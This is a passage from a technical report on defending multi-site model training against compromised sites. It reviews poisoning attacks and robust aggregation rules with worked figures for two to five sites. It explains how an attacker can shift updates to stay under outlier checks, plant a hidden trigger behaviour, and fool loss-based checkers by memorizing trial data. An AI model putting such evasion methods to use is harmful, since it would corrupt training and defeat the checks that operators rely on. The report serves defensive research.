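If all workers draw on the same data, an attacker who can't see the honest updates can still estimate their mean and spread from the corrupted workers' own updates. A single compromised site has only one update per merge, but the attacker could split the site's batch among its chips and measure how much the chips' gradients differ.

Baruch and colleagues first tested how much a steady shift hurts training. They shifted the updates from all 51 workers and took a plain average, so the merged update moved by exactly zσ.

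| Shift of the merged update | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation (σ) of one worker's gradient noise halved accuracy on CIFAR-10. One bad site can push the median of three by 0.56σ on average and the trimmed mean of five by 0.34σ, so shifts of about this size are possible with a few sites. However, σ would be smaller relative to the gradient at a data center that processes a large batch.

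With only 20% of workers corrupted and z = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. Averaging did best because it dilutes a small shift among all the workers, although a single extreme update would have ruined the average.

An attacker may want to plant a hidden behavior in the model rather than make it less accurate, and accuracy tests would miss this. In one MNIST experiment, Baruch and colleagues made the model classify almost any digit with a bright square in the corner as a zero. The attack worked under each of three robust aggregation rules, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

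### The published shift is tiny with three to five sites

*A Little Is Enough* includes a formula for the largest safe z. The corrupted workers all send the same value and want it to become the median. For that, they need a majority on their side, so some honest workers must happen to send values that are even further out. With n workers, f of them corrupted, the number of honest workers to win over is

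s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker then chooses the largest z for which a normally distributed value lies below μ + zσ with probability less than (n − s)/n. For example, 24 corrupted workers out of 50 need two honest ones, which gives a probability of 0.96 and a z of 1.75.

The formula has two versions. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) attributes to Baruch and colleagues a version that uses the probability (n − f − s)/(n − f). This version makes more sense, since the attacker can gain support only from the n − f honest workers. The table gives values of z for a few sites under both versions, calculated from the formulas rather than taken from a publication.

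| Sites | Bad sites | Honest sites to win over | z, first version | z, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

With one bad site, the second version gives no shift when there are three or five sites in total. With four, it gives a shift in the wrong direction, because two of the three honest sites would have to lie beyond the false value.

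A small run is still not safe, because an attacker can move the median even when its own value isn't the median. If the two honest sites in a three-site run send 2 and 4, an attacker that uses the published shift of 0.43σ moves the median to 2.57. Sending any value below 2 moves it to 2, more than twice as far from the honest mean of 3. The smaller shift is useful mainly against an operator who also checks for outliers. An experiment that applied the published formula to three sites would therefore underestimate what an attacker can do.

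### Reversing the direction of progress

Most guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the merged update and the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that, for training to make progress, the merged update also has to point in roughly the same direction as the true gradient, so that their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is positive. Near the end of training the gradient is short, so even a small error can reverse the merged update's direction.

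In *Fall of Empires*, the attacker sends the honest mean multiplied by −ε. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* describes both this attack and the one in *A Little Is Enough* as adding a multiple of some vector to an estimate of the gradient. That vector is the standard deviation of each weight in *A Little Is Enough* and the gradient with its sign reversed in *Fall of Empires*.

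The best ε for the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. The median limits the effect of a large value but doesn't ignore it, so a large ε works well. Krum rejects distant updates, so the attacker needs a small ε. Xie and colleagues tested both rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine for the median and 11 for Krum. The median failed for the positive values of ε they tried, and training stalled even when the attackers sent only zeros. Krum failed for small values and for ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. This explains why Krum had looked safe in its original tests, where the attackers sent a very long reversed vector.

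One of the paper's examples has five participants. Three honest ones send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction from the honest mean.

Xie and colleagues' theorem for the median applies when n = 2f + 1, as with three sites and one bad, or five sites and two bad. Under the theorem, an attacker can reverse the average update if the gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1) in every weight. For three sites this threshold is σ, which overstates the danger, because with normal noise the attacker shifts the median by only 0.56σ on average. For five sites with two bad, the threshold is 0.71σ, while the average shift with normal noise is 0.85σ.

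Their theorem for Krum doesn't apply to five sites with one bad. It requires

n − f > 2(ε + 2)² / ε² + 2

and the right-hand side is always greater than 4. The proof relies on many attackers sending identical updates. In the experiment with 25 workers, Krum compared each update with its 12 nearest neighbors, and each false update had ten identical copies among them, at distance zero. A single bad site among five has no copies, so both of its nearest neighbors are honest.

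A lone attacker can still make Krum select a reversed gradient if the honest updates are noisy enough. Under the noise model in the previous section, a reversed gradient ε times the original length is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other whenever the noise in each honest update is more than 1 + ε times as long as the gradient. With five sites and a total batch equal to the noise scale, the noise is 2.2 times as long as the gradient, so Krum would select a reversed gradient of up to 1.2 times the original length. With a batch ten times larger, the noise is 0.7 times as long as the gradient and the attack fails.

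### Copying an honest site

In the Mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all the Byzantine workers copy the update of one honest worker. No rule can filter out the copies without the risk of removing the original too. The attack gives the copied worker's data too much influence relative to the other honest workers' data. To choose a target, the attacker watches the honest updates for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they differ most, and copies the worker whose update lies furthest along it.

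Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. For the uneven case, they sorted the images by digit and cut them into equal parts, so each honest worker saw only one or two digits. They also tested bucketing, a remedy that averages the updates in random groups (of two, in their tests) before applying the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Shared data | Uneven data | Uneven data, with bucketing |
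|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Copying is even more powerful with three sites. A robust rule has to return the value that two sites share, as with the updates 0, 0 and 1 that set the floor of κ, so if C copies A's update, B's update has no effect. When the sites hold different data, the model stops learning from the data that only B has.

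With shared data, the damage is limited because A's noise changes direction from step to step, so the copy doesn't push the model consistently in one direction. The run progresses as if it had one site, as it also does under Krum with three honest sites.

Bucketing would help little here. Grouping three or four sites in twos leaves the aggregator with only two inputs, one of which includes the bad site. Grouping five sites this way leaves three inputs, so the run has the same protection against one bad site as a three-site run.

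### Seventeen participants, four of them bad

Allouah and colleagues ran a broader comparison to test nearest-neighbor mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbors before applying the aggregation rule. They trained a small image network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and divided the digits among the workers very unevenly. They ran each setup with five random seeds, for 800 steps with 25 images per worker per step. Without faults, accuracy was 98.03%.

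The experiments included optimized versions of the first two attacks, as well as Mimic. In the two simpler attacks, the Byzantine workers either reverse the sign of their gradients or train on wrong labels. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Wrong labels | Reversed sign | Mimic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 10.28 | 12.76 | 51.17 | 86.78 | 10.19 |
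| Krum, with mixing | 78.30 | 70.07 | 93.07 | 82.44 | 97.69 | 70.07 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 68.74 | 19.48 | 33.34 | 27.96 | 64.01 | 19.48 |
| Median, with mixing | 80.52 | 75.20 | 93.42 | 85.10 | 97.38 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 76.16 | 69.96 | 36.87 | 27.45 | 89.83 | 27.45 |
| Trimmed mean, with mixing | 79.04 | 79.91 | 94.75 | 84.78 | 96.02 | 79.04 |
| Geometric median | 92.01 | 65.61 | 93.94 | 57.86 | 96.85 | 57.86 |
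| Geometric median, with mixing | 81.26 | 75.27 | 94.23 | 86.33 | 97.17 | 75.27 |

Mixing raised the worst-case accuracy of every rule to between 70 and 79%, while bucketing reached only 36 to 43%. Mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy under one attack but still improved its worst case. Some results varied widely between seeds; the trimmed mean's 36.87%, for instance, has a standard deviation of about 21 points.

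These figures also somewhat favor the defender, because they are the highest accuracy each run reached at any point in the 800 steps. Final accuracy may have been lower.

The experiment had four bad workers out of 17 (23.5%), which is close to one site in four, and the lowest possible κ is similar, at 0.44 for the experiment and 0.5 for four sites. Mixing may still not work as well with three or four sites, where each mixed update averages only two or three of the originals, respectively, compared with 13 in the experiment. At three sites, mixing raises the attacker's average push on the median from 0.56 to 0.71σ√d, so the experiment doesn't justify adding it there.

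### The tests closest to a multi-site run

Two papers from 2026 come somewhat closer to the case of a few sites. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) combined the trimmed mean with momentum and had each worker send only part of its update. They used ten honest workers and between one and nine Byzantine ones, so the smallest group had 11 members. Their models had about 12,000 parameters for MNIST and 11 million for CIFAR-10. With one or three attackers using the *Fall of Empires* method, accuracy exceeded 92.5% on MNIST, even when workers sent a tenth or less of each update, and exceeded 70% on CIFAR-10. But one attacker among 11 workers is a much smaller share than one site in three, four or five.

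*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) addresses federated learning among organizations such as hospitals and banks. Its method learns how much weight to give each participant. The paper reports accuracy on MNIST with 200 participants, 40% of them malicious, and plots the weights for a group of ten, in which the malicious participants' weights quickly shrink. The method's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of malicious ones, so a run with one malicious site needs at least four sites in total.

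None of these experiments had five or fewer participants, and none trained a language model. Experiments of either kind may exist, but this report is not based on a dedicated search for them.

### Which differences help the defender

A company that shuffles its data is better placed than the defenders in most of these experiments. Under Mimic, shared data raised Krum's accuracy from 37% to 90%. In Allouah and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with two bad workers out of 17 and only mildly uneven data, runs that used the rules with mixing learned almost as fast under the wrong-label attack as a run without attackers. Shared data does not stop every attack, though. Baruch and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both assumed that all workers drew on the same distribution, and their attacks still worked.

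Those two attacks depend on noise, so larger batches are the more relevant difference. Xie and colleagues used only 50 images per worker. A language-model run with batches well above the noise scale would have less noise to hide a false update.

Having fewer participants is less of a disadvantage than it seems. Averaging over more workers reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias from a fixed share of them. With normally distributed noise, four attackers out of 17 workers can shift the trimmed mean by 0.48σ, compared with 0.42σ for one attacker out of four sites. If both runs use the same total batch size, each of the 17 workers has about twice as much noise as each of the four sites, so the shift is more than twice as large in absolute terms. This calculation applies only to shared data. When the data are uneven, a larger group is more likely to include several honest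 workers with similar data, whose updates can support one another.

### Which differences help the attacker

Language-model training runs last far longer than the 800 steps in Allouah and colleagues' experiment, which gives the noise scale more time to grow past the batch size. The attacker also doesn't need to cause the dramatic failures in the tables. If an attack slowed an expensive run by 10%, the operator might blame the data or the learning rate.

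Merging less often probably gives the attacker a further advantage. The abstract of *A Little Is Enough* gives high variance between workers' gradients as the condition for its attack. DiLoCo-style training can meet that condition even when sites share data, because honest sites' outer gradients are nearly perpendicular to one another. If those gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, with independent noise three times as long as their shared part, Krum with five sites would accept a gradient that points opposite to the shared part and is up to twice as long. The attacker would have to estimate the shared direction, for example from earlier merges.

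## Adding past updates or a trusted reference

The rules described so far use only the current updates at each merge and ignore which site sent each one. With two sites, there is no majority when they disagree. With three to five, one site can keep pushing the model in the same direction while its updates stay within the honest range. To do better, the coordinator needs more information. It can compare each site's updates with that site's past ones, which mainly helps against slow, steady pushes, or it can use a trusted site or dataset, which can also settle a disagreement between two sites.

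The figures for two to five sites in this section come from simple arithmetic unless the text names a source.

### What a rule without memory misses

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the participants' names in every round leaves its result unchanged. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property. Suppose site C always sends a value slightly below the honest mean. Once the names are shuffled, the record looks much like one in which three honest sites take turns sending low values.

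Any such method can provably be left with an error that doesn't shrink however long training lasts. The formal result requires at least four bad participants, so it doesn't strictly cover one bad site among five. But one site can steadily push the median of three by 0.56σ because of the same weakness.

Memory of past updates helps only if the bad site stays the same. If the attacker could send updates as a different site in every round, the impossibility result would apply to methods with memory too. The coordinator therefore has to know which site sent each update.

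### Running totals

Over many steps, a steady push adds up faster than random noise does. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, base their method, ByzantineSGD, on this difference. The coordinator keeps two totals for each site i:

Bᵢ = sum of the site's gradients so far

Aᵢ = sum of ⟨gradient, xₜ − x₁⟩ so far

Here xₜ is the model at step t, x₁ is the starting model, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The coordinator compares each site's total with a median of all the sites' totals and permanently removes any site whose total is too far from that median. It also removes a site if even one of its gradients is far from the others.

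The second total detects errors that cancel in the first. Suppose the model moves back and forth around its starting point, and a bad site adds 1 to the gradient whenever the model is to the right and subtracts 1 whenever it is to the left. These errors sum to about zero, but each one pushes the model back toward the start. The products of the errors and the model's displacement all have the same sign, so they add up in Aᵢ.

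If the noise in one gradient is never longer than V, the threshold for Bᵢ in a run of T steps with n sites is

4V · √(T · log(16nT / q))

where q is the accepted probability of failure. Under the published analysis, a bad site's total can be at most two and a half times this far from the true one without being caught. With three sites and q = 1%, that allows an average error of 0.42V per step over 10,000 steps, but only 0.047V over a million. The coordinator divides the sum of the remaining gradients by three, so the merged update moves by a third of this.

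The test as originally printed has a gap that matters with three sites. The coordinator may use any site as its reference point if more than half of the totals, including the site's own, lie within the threshold. With three sites, a bad site can qualify by staying within range of one honest site. If the coordinator chooses it, the other honest site can fall outside the range and be permanently removed. Doubling the threshold for removal prevents this, but lets a bad site's total drift 40% further.

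ByzantineSGD has an advantage over the median because the remaining error shrinks as the run gets longer. But the proof requires an honest majority, noise with a strict upper limit and a convex loss, which language models don't have. Karimireddy and colleagues discuss a later extension to non-convex losses, which still needs the strict limit on noise. They also consider permanent removal a high-risk decision. That seems especially true with only a few sites, since wrongly removing one of three loses a third of the computing power and leaves two sites that can't outvote each other.

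The sites also need to share data, because an honest laboratory with unusual data sends updates that differ from the others' in the same direction at every step, and a running total can't distinguish this from an attack.

### Momentum at each site

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a gentler use of history. Each site sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

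mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t − 1)

The coordinator then applies a robust rule to these averages. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient gets a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and so on. If the noise is independent between steps, its variance falls to

σ² · (1 − β) / (1 + β)

which is σ²/19, so the standard deviation drops to about 0.23σ. The median of three still lets an attacker choose any value between the two honest ones, but those values are now much closer together. The average push falls from 0.56σ to 0.13σ. When the total batch equals the noise scale, this lowers the share of the gradient that an attacker can cancel from 98% to about 22%.

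| Momentum (β) | Push on median, three sites | Push on trimmed mean, four sites | Push on trimmed mean, five sites | Average age of a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56σ | 0.42σ | 0.34σ | 0 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.13σ | 0.10σ | 0.08σ | 9 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.04σ | 0.03σ | 0.02σ | 99 steps |

The drawback of momentum is the lag shown in the last column. Old gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model, so too much momentum makes training slow to react to new ones. The lag should be acceptable at β = 0.9, since ordinary training often uses that much momentum.

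The averaging over time has to happen before the robust rule. If the coordinator takes the median of raw gradients and then averages the results, it averages values that the attacker has already shifted, and the shift stays at 0.56σ. The outer momentum in DiLoCo comes after the merge, so it doesn't provide this protection.

DiLoCo could still benefit from momentum on each site's outer gradients. If honest outer gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 would raise it to about 0.68 and reduce an attacker's push from 1.7 to about 0.39 times the length of the honest gradients' shared part. The attacker could then slow training but not reverse it. These figures assume that the differences between sites are independent from one merge to the next, which nobody seems to have tested. Momentum would also add a lag of nine merges, or 216 training steps if sites merge every 24 steps.

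Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum can bring the error toward zero in a long run, even when the loss isn't convex. Their theorem requires β to move closer to 1 and the step size to shrink as the run gets longer. With β fixed at 0.9, the attacker's push remains 0.13σ.

The theorem works with any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most

c · (f/n) · ρ²

where ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates and c is a constant. With one bad site, the trimmed mean's exact κ of 1/(n − 2) translates into c = n / (2(n − 1)), or 0.75, 0.67 and 0.63 for three, four and five sites. The combination of momentum and a trimmed mean therefore has a usable guarantee at these sizes, provided the sites share data.

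In the paper's experiments, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Five of them were bad, or 11 in tests of the *Fall of Empires* attack. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, particularly against that attack and the one in *A Little Is Enough*.

### Clipping around the previous update

The same paper introduced centered clipping. The coordinator starts from a center v, usually the previous merged update, and lets each site move it by a limited amount:

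v′ = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

Here xᵢ is site i's update and τ is the clipping radius. An update within τ of the center counts in full, and if it is further away, the coordinator shortens its difference from the center to length τ. No site can move the result by more than τ/n in one pass, even with only two sites.

Suppose the previous merged update was 3 and τ is 2. Honest site A sends 4 and compromised site B sends −17. A's difference from the previous update is 1, which is within τ and stays unchanged. B's difference is −20, which is clipped to −2. The new merged update is 3 + (1 − 2)/2 = 2.5, whereas plain averaging would have given −6.5.

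The attacker can repeat this, however. If both sites keep sending the same values, the center moves to 2.25, then 2.125, and approaches 2, where A pulls it up by 2 and B pulls it down by 2. If A's honest update then rises to 10, clipping still limits A's pull to 2, and B can cancel it. B can't make the model jump, but it can hold the merged update at 2 indefinitely when the correct update is 10.

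More sites help because the honest ones together pull the center harder than the attacker does. If the honest sites all agree, one bad site among n can keep the center τ/(n − 1) away from their value, which is τ/2, τ/3 and τ/4 for three, four and five sites. From further away, the center moves back toward the honest value. With two sites it doesn't move back, and noise makes it drift slowly away with no fixed limit, because part of the honest site's clipped difference then points sideways while the attacker can use the full length τ in one direction.

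The published guarantee for centered clipping covers at most 10% bad participants, so a run with one bad site would need at least nine honest ones. One term in the bound multiplies the starting error by 9.7f/n at each pass, where f/n is the fraction of bad participants. With one bad site in three, that factor is 3.2, so the bound grows with every pass. The other term has a constant of 4,000, which, according to the paper, was not optimized. Centered clipping may work with fewer sites, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

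Centered clipping did well in the experiments. In one, 16 workers trained on handwritten digits with no attacker, and each digit class was half as common as the one before. The median-based rules learned only the two most common classes and reached 75% accuracy, while centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. But with three or four sites, the trimmed mean is identical to the median and would lose this advantage. Each worker also used only one image per step, which makes rare classes far easier to discard than they would be with a data center's large batches.

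In another test, accuracy was stable for clipping radii (τ) from 0.1 to 1,000. An attacker who used the whole radius would do far more damage at 1,000 than at 0.1, so the attacks in the test probably didn't use all of it. A company with two sites would need to choose τ more carefully.

### A site's own update as the center

An honest site can also use its own update as the center. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi developed this idea in 2022 for networks without a coordinator. With two sites, A would compute

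x_A + ½ · clip(x_B − x_A)

where clip shortens a vector to length τ if it is longer. If A has 3, B sends −17 and τ is 4, A uses 3 − 2 = 1. The result can never be more than τ/2 from A's own update, and the center can't drift from round to round because A recomputes it from its own data.

This gives an honest site, A, a firm bound even when its only partner is Byzantine. It doesn't contradict the limit on two-site voting, because A relies on knowing that it is honest.

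To use all of an honest partner's work, A can set τ to σ√(2d), the usual distance between two honest updates. Despite the bound, a dishonest partner can then push A's result by 0.71σ√d at every merge. Momentum of 0.9 at both sites reduces this to 0.16σ√d. If the updates differ by more than τ, the two sites compute different results, and their copies of the model no longer match.

### When the attacker has a majority for one round

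A five-site run with one bad site has a four-to-one honest majority, but if three honest sites go offline, half of the remaining updates are bad. A bad site could do even more damage if it were briefly the only one connected to the coordinator.

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, limit what can happen in such a round. In most rounds, participants don't send a full gradient. Each computes how much its gradient changed between the last two versions of the model, using the same data for both. The coordinator clips these changes, combines them with a robust rule and adds the result to its previous estimate:

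new estimate = old estimate + Agg(clip(gradient changes))

The clipping radius is proportional to how far the model just moved. If the loss is smooth, a small move changes the gradient only slightly, so clipping hardly affects honest sites. Clipping also keeps the error that attackers can add small, even when every participant in the round is Byzantine.

Small errors could still accumulate, so the coordinator periodically calls on a larger group and recomputes the estimate from full gradients. These rounds need an honest majority, so at least three sites must take part if one is bad, and at least five if two are bad. The method also requires fewer than half of all participants in the system to be bad.

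In one test with 15 good and 5 bad workers, the server sampled four workers per round. Whenever bad workers made up a majority of the sample, they tried to move the model back to its starting point. The model reached the optimum with clipping but stayed at its starting point without it.

That was a simple convex problem. Full gradients over a language model's training data would take far too much computation, and the paper acknowledges that this type of method works poorly for neural networks. For those, it proposes clipping each site's momentum around the previous merged update, much like centered clipping, but gives no proof for this version.

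Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, avoid bad majorities in another way. The coordinator stores every participant's latest momentum and includes it in the vote when that participant is absent. If p is the probability that a participant takes part in a round, and α plays the role of 1 − β, the rule is

- for a participant that is present: m ← (1 − αp) · m + α · gradient
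- for one that is absent: m ← (1 − αp) · m

An absent site's vote therefore fades toward zero. The coordinator stores one extra vector per site, a modest burden with five sites.

Suppose a three-site run has two honest sites, A and B, and a malicious site, C, and B drops out. With B's stored vote, the median for each weight lies between B's old value and A's current one. If B stays away for a long time, its stored vote approaches zero, and C can set the median anywhere between zero and A's value, which lets it stop progress but not reverse A's direction.

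The convergence theorem also limits how many participants may be bad. For the trimmed mean with one bad site and shared data, the condition works out as

α(1 − p) < (n − 1) / 30

With α = 0.1, three sites meet the condition if each takes part in more than a third of the rounds, and four or five sites meet it at any participation rate. The theorem assumes that absences are random and independent, but a power failure might keep a site away for thousands of consecutive rounds.

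In tests with 25 clients, five of them bad, the method usually had the highest final accuracy, even when only 10% of clients took part in each round. It did poorly with some aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody has yet designed an attack specifically against stored momentum.

The methods in both papers need an honest majority overall. Past updates can't remove that requirement for two sites that have disagreed from the start, because the record would be the same whichever site was honest. They are more useful if an attacker takes over a site partway through training, because the site's earlier honest updates then serve as a reference for its later ones, unless the attacker changes the updates very slowly.

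### A trusted site and the cost of noise

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, assumes that the coordinator has a small clean dataset. The coordinator computes its own update g₀ on this data and gives each participant the score

sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the two updates. It rescales every gᵢ to the length of g₀ and averages them in proportion to their scores. An update that points away from the reference gets no weight, and a very long one has no extra effect.

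A company with two sites might trust site A and use its update as the reference, while also including it in the average. If the total batch size equals the noise scale, the squared noise in each site's gradient is twice the squared signal, and two honest gradients have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. Site A's score is 1 because its update is compared with itself, while site B's is 1/3 even though it is honest. Normalizing the scores gives weights of 75% and 25%. The weighted average has 25% more noise variance than a plain average of the two sites, which is equivalent to averaging 1.6 sites instead of two.

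If B is compromised, the attacker can do much more damage by seeing A's update before sending B's. He can then exploit the noise in A's update by choosing a vector that resembles the update but opposes the true gradient, which can cancel up to 58% of the average step. If B has to send its update first, the attacker can cancel only about 7%. He can still combine a useful gradient with a push of up to 0.36 times the true gradient's length in an unrelated direction.

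FLTrust would suit DiLoCo poorly. Early in training, a similarity of 0.1 would give an honest second site 9% of the weight. Near the end, when the measured similarities are slightly negative, that site would get no weight and its work would be wasted.

A separate reference avoids the bias toward A. If the coordinator computes g₀ on data that neither site used for its update, both honest sites get about the same score. They then share the weight equally, however noisy their updates are.

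### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

The coordinator can also try out each update and measure whether the model improves. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, keep a small trial dataset on the server for this purpose. If L is the loss on the trial data, x is the model and γ is the step size, an update's score in their method Bant is

θᵢ = max(0, L(x) − L(x − γgᵢ))

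The coordinator divides each site's score by the total and averages the result with the site's earlier weight. It ignores any update that would raise the trial loss in the current round.

In the one-weight model from the start of the report, the loss is (w − 3)², w = 5 and γ = 0.1. An honest gradient of 4 moves w to 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56, so it scores 1.44. A reversed gradient of −4 raises the loss, so it scores zero. A weak gradient of 1 scores 0.39. If one site sends the honest gradient and another sends the weak one, the second site gets about 21% of the weight. The method doesn't need an honest majority. If the server is honest, one honest site can outweigh any number of bad ones.

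In a convex problem, if each update lowers the trial loss, a weighted average of them lowers it too. This may not hold for neural networks, where two updates that each help may do harm when combined. A second version, Autobant, therefore searches for the weights that give the lowest trial loss after the merge. Simbant instead compares the predictions of each site's updated model with those of the server's model.

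Zeno, which has the same authors as *Fall of Empires*, had earlier scored updates by their effect on a validation loss. Molodtsov and colleagues report an error in its convergence proof. Zeno draws a new validation sample in each round, and the proof treats the updated model as independent of that sample, although the sample helped determine it. The newer proofs instead include an error term that shrinks as the trial set grows.

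The paper includes a test with only five participants, each representing a hospital with 10,000 to 20,000 heart recordings. The server had 100 trial recordings from a public dataset. The table shows results for detecting atrial fibrillation, measured as the square root of sensitivity times specificity. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives every patient the same diagnosis scores 0.

| Method | No attack | Wrong labels, three of five bad | Fall of Empires, four of five bad | A Little Is Enough, two of five bad |
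|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with Adam | 0.956 | 0.262 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| Centered clipping | 0.949 | 0.285 | 0.084 | 0.530 |
| Centered clipping with mixing | 0.954 | 0.840 | 0.027 | 0.876 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Zeno | 0.921 | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| Autobant | 0.953 | 0.790 | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| Simbant | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.946 |

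These results are the closest match to a five-site run, and they strongly favor trial data. They also slightly overstate Bant's performance. Its F1 score, which penalizes false alarms more when a disease is rare, fell from 0.830 to 0.676 with four bad hospitals. The developers of the three best methods ran the comparison, and the attackers did not try to fool the trial test.

Bant took about 12% longer per round than ordinary training, although the timings varied by almost as much. For a language model, the added computation depends on the size of the trial set. Scoring two sites takes three evaluations, one before the updates and one after each. If an evaluation takes a third as much computation as a training pass over the same text, a trial set 1% as large as the batch adds about 1% to the training computation.

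Loss tests also suit DiLoCo better than cosine similarity does. Two outer gradients can be nearly perpendicular and still both improve the model, because each contains many steps of training. Templar's Gauntlet used a loss test in a training run that anyone could join, which produced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. It measures the loss before and after applying a contributor's outer gradient, and keeps a rating of each contributor over time. It therefore combines a reference with a record of past behavior. However, it was built to decide whom to pay, and a paid contributor has different aims from an attacker who wants to plant something in the model.

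The trial data should be separate from the sites' training batches. If the coordinator scores the two noisy gradients from the FLTrust example on A's own batch, A's update appears to reduce the loss three times as much as B's, so the weights are again 75% and 25%.

### Sorting sites into good and bad

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) have the server measure the loss of each client's model on trusted data and divide the models into two groups by loss. One group starts with the lowest-loss model and the other with the highest-loss model, and a standard clustering method assigns the rest. The server then averages only the low-loss group. The method needs an honest server and one honest client, but the server doesn't have to know how many clients are bad.

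They tested it with ten clients that shared the same kind of data, five of which began attacking after round 15 of 50. On CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, its accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.0% without an attack, 65.1% for MultiKrum and 33.2% for the median. On handwritten digits, clustering reached 98.4% and MultiKrum only 49.8%.

The method has a serious drawback with few sites because it always forms two groups when the losses differ. With two honest sites, it discards one at every merge, so the run gets no benefit from its second site. With three honest sites, it discards one or two.

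The division also makes an attack more rewarding, because the coordinator uses the compromised site's model alone if its trial loss is even slightly lower than the honest model's. The attacker could achieve this by training a little longer than the honest site, then adding a hidden behavior that doesn't affect the trial loss. Bant would give the same model about half the weight. Kritharakis and colleagues bound the loss of the merged model relative to the honest ones, but a model with a hidden behavior can satisfy that bound.

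### What the checker can miss

All of these methods replace trust in the sites with trust in whoever runs the check. If the coordinator is at site A, an attacker who takes over A can give site B a score of zero and send any update he likes. A two-site company that adopts such a method has in effect decided that A is safe, because the method protects only against B.

The trial data also has to stay secret or change often. An attacker who knows the 100 heart recordings could train a model to memorize them, which would raise his score without improving the model for other patients. If the samples change every round, the coordinator should choose them after the sites have sent their updates, so that the attacker can't memorize them in advance.

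Even a test on secret data can detect only the problems that the data covers. A loss test would probably miss a hidden behavior such as the bright-square trigger that Baruch and colleagues planted. Suppose an honest update lowers the trial loss by 1 unit, and planting such a behavior reduces that improvement by 0.01. The attacker's update then scores 0.99 and gets 49.7% of the weight in a two-site merge. Karimireddy and colleagues treat such hidden behaviors as a separate, open problem.

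A gap in the trial set can also hurt an honest site. If only one site has text in a rare language and the trial set has none, the test can't detect improvement in that language, so an update that improves it but makes the model slightly worse elsewhere may score zero. The operator can add samples of every important subject, but can't add a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows.

Combining a loss test with clipping would limit how much a harmful update could change the model in one merge. This would slow an attacker trying to plant a hidden behavior, but a patient attacker could still do it over many merges, using updates that each pass the test.

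### Keeping more than one model

An operator who can't tell which site is honest could postpone the decision. List-decodable learning produces a short list of candidates, at least one of which is good. LiD-FL applies this to federated learning by having the server maintain a list of models. The method can work when more than half of the participants are bad.

For two sites, the simplest version is to let A and B train separate models. If one site is honest throughout, its model is clean. The operator then has time to test both models much more thoroughly than the coordinator could at every merge. The drawback is that each model gets only half of the computing power and doesn't benefit from the other site's training.

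The coordinator needs a longer list of candidates when fewer sites are honest. If three of five sites may be bad, it might receive the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and 7. Either pair could be the honest one, so the coordinator has to keep at least two candidates. If four may be bad, any single site could be the honest one, and the coordinator may need to keep five candidates.

A practical compromise is to merge updates normally while the sites agree, and to split the run only after a serious disagreement. Both branches would start from the last saved model the operator still trusts. The operator would train two models only during the investigation, but an attacker whose updates never cause a disagreement would never cause a split.

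## Where the aggregate is computed, and whether all sites see the same values
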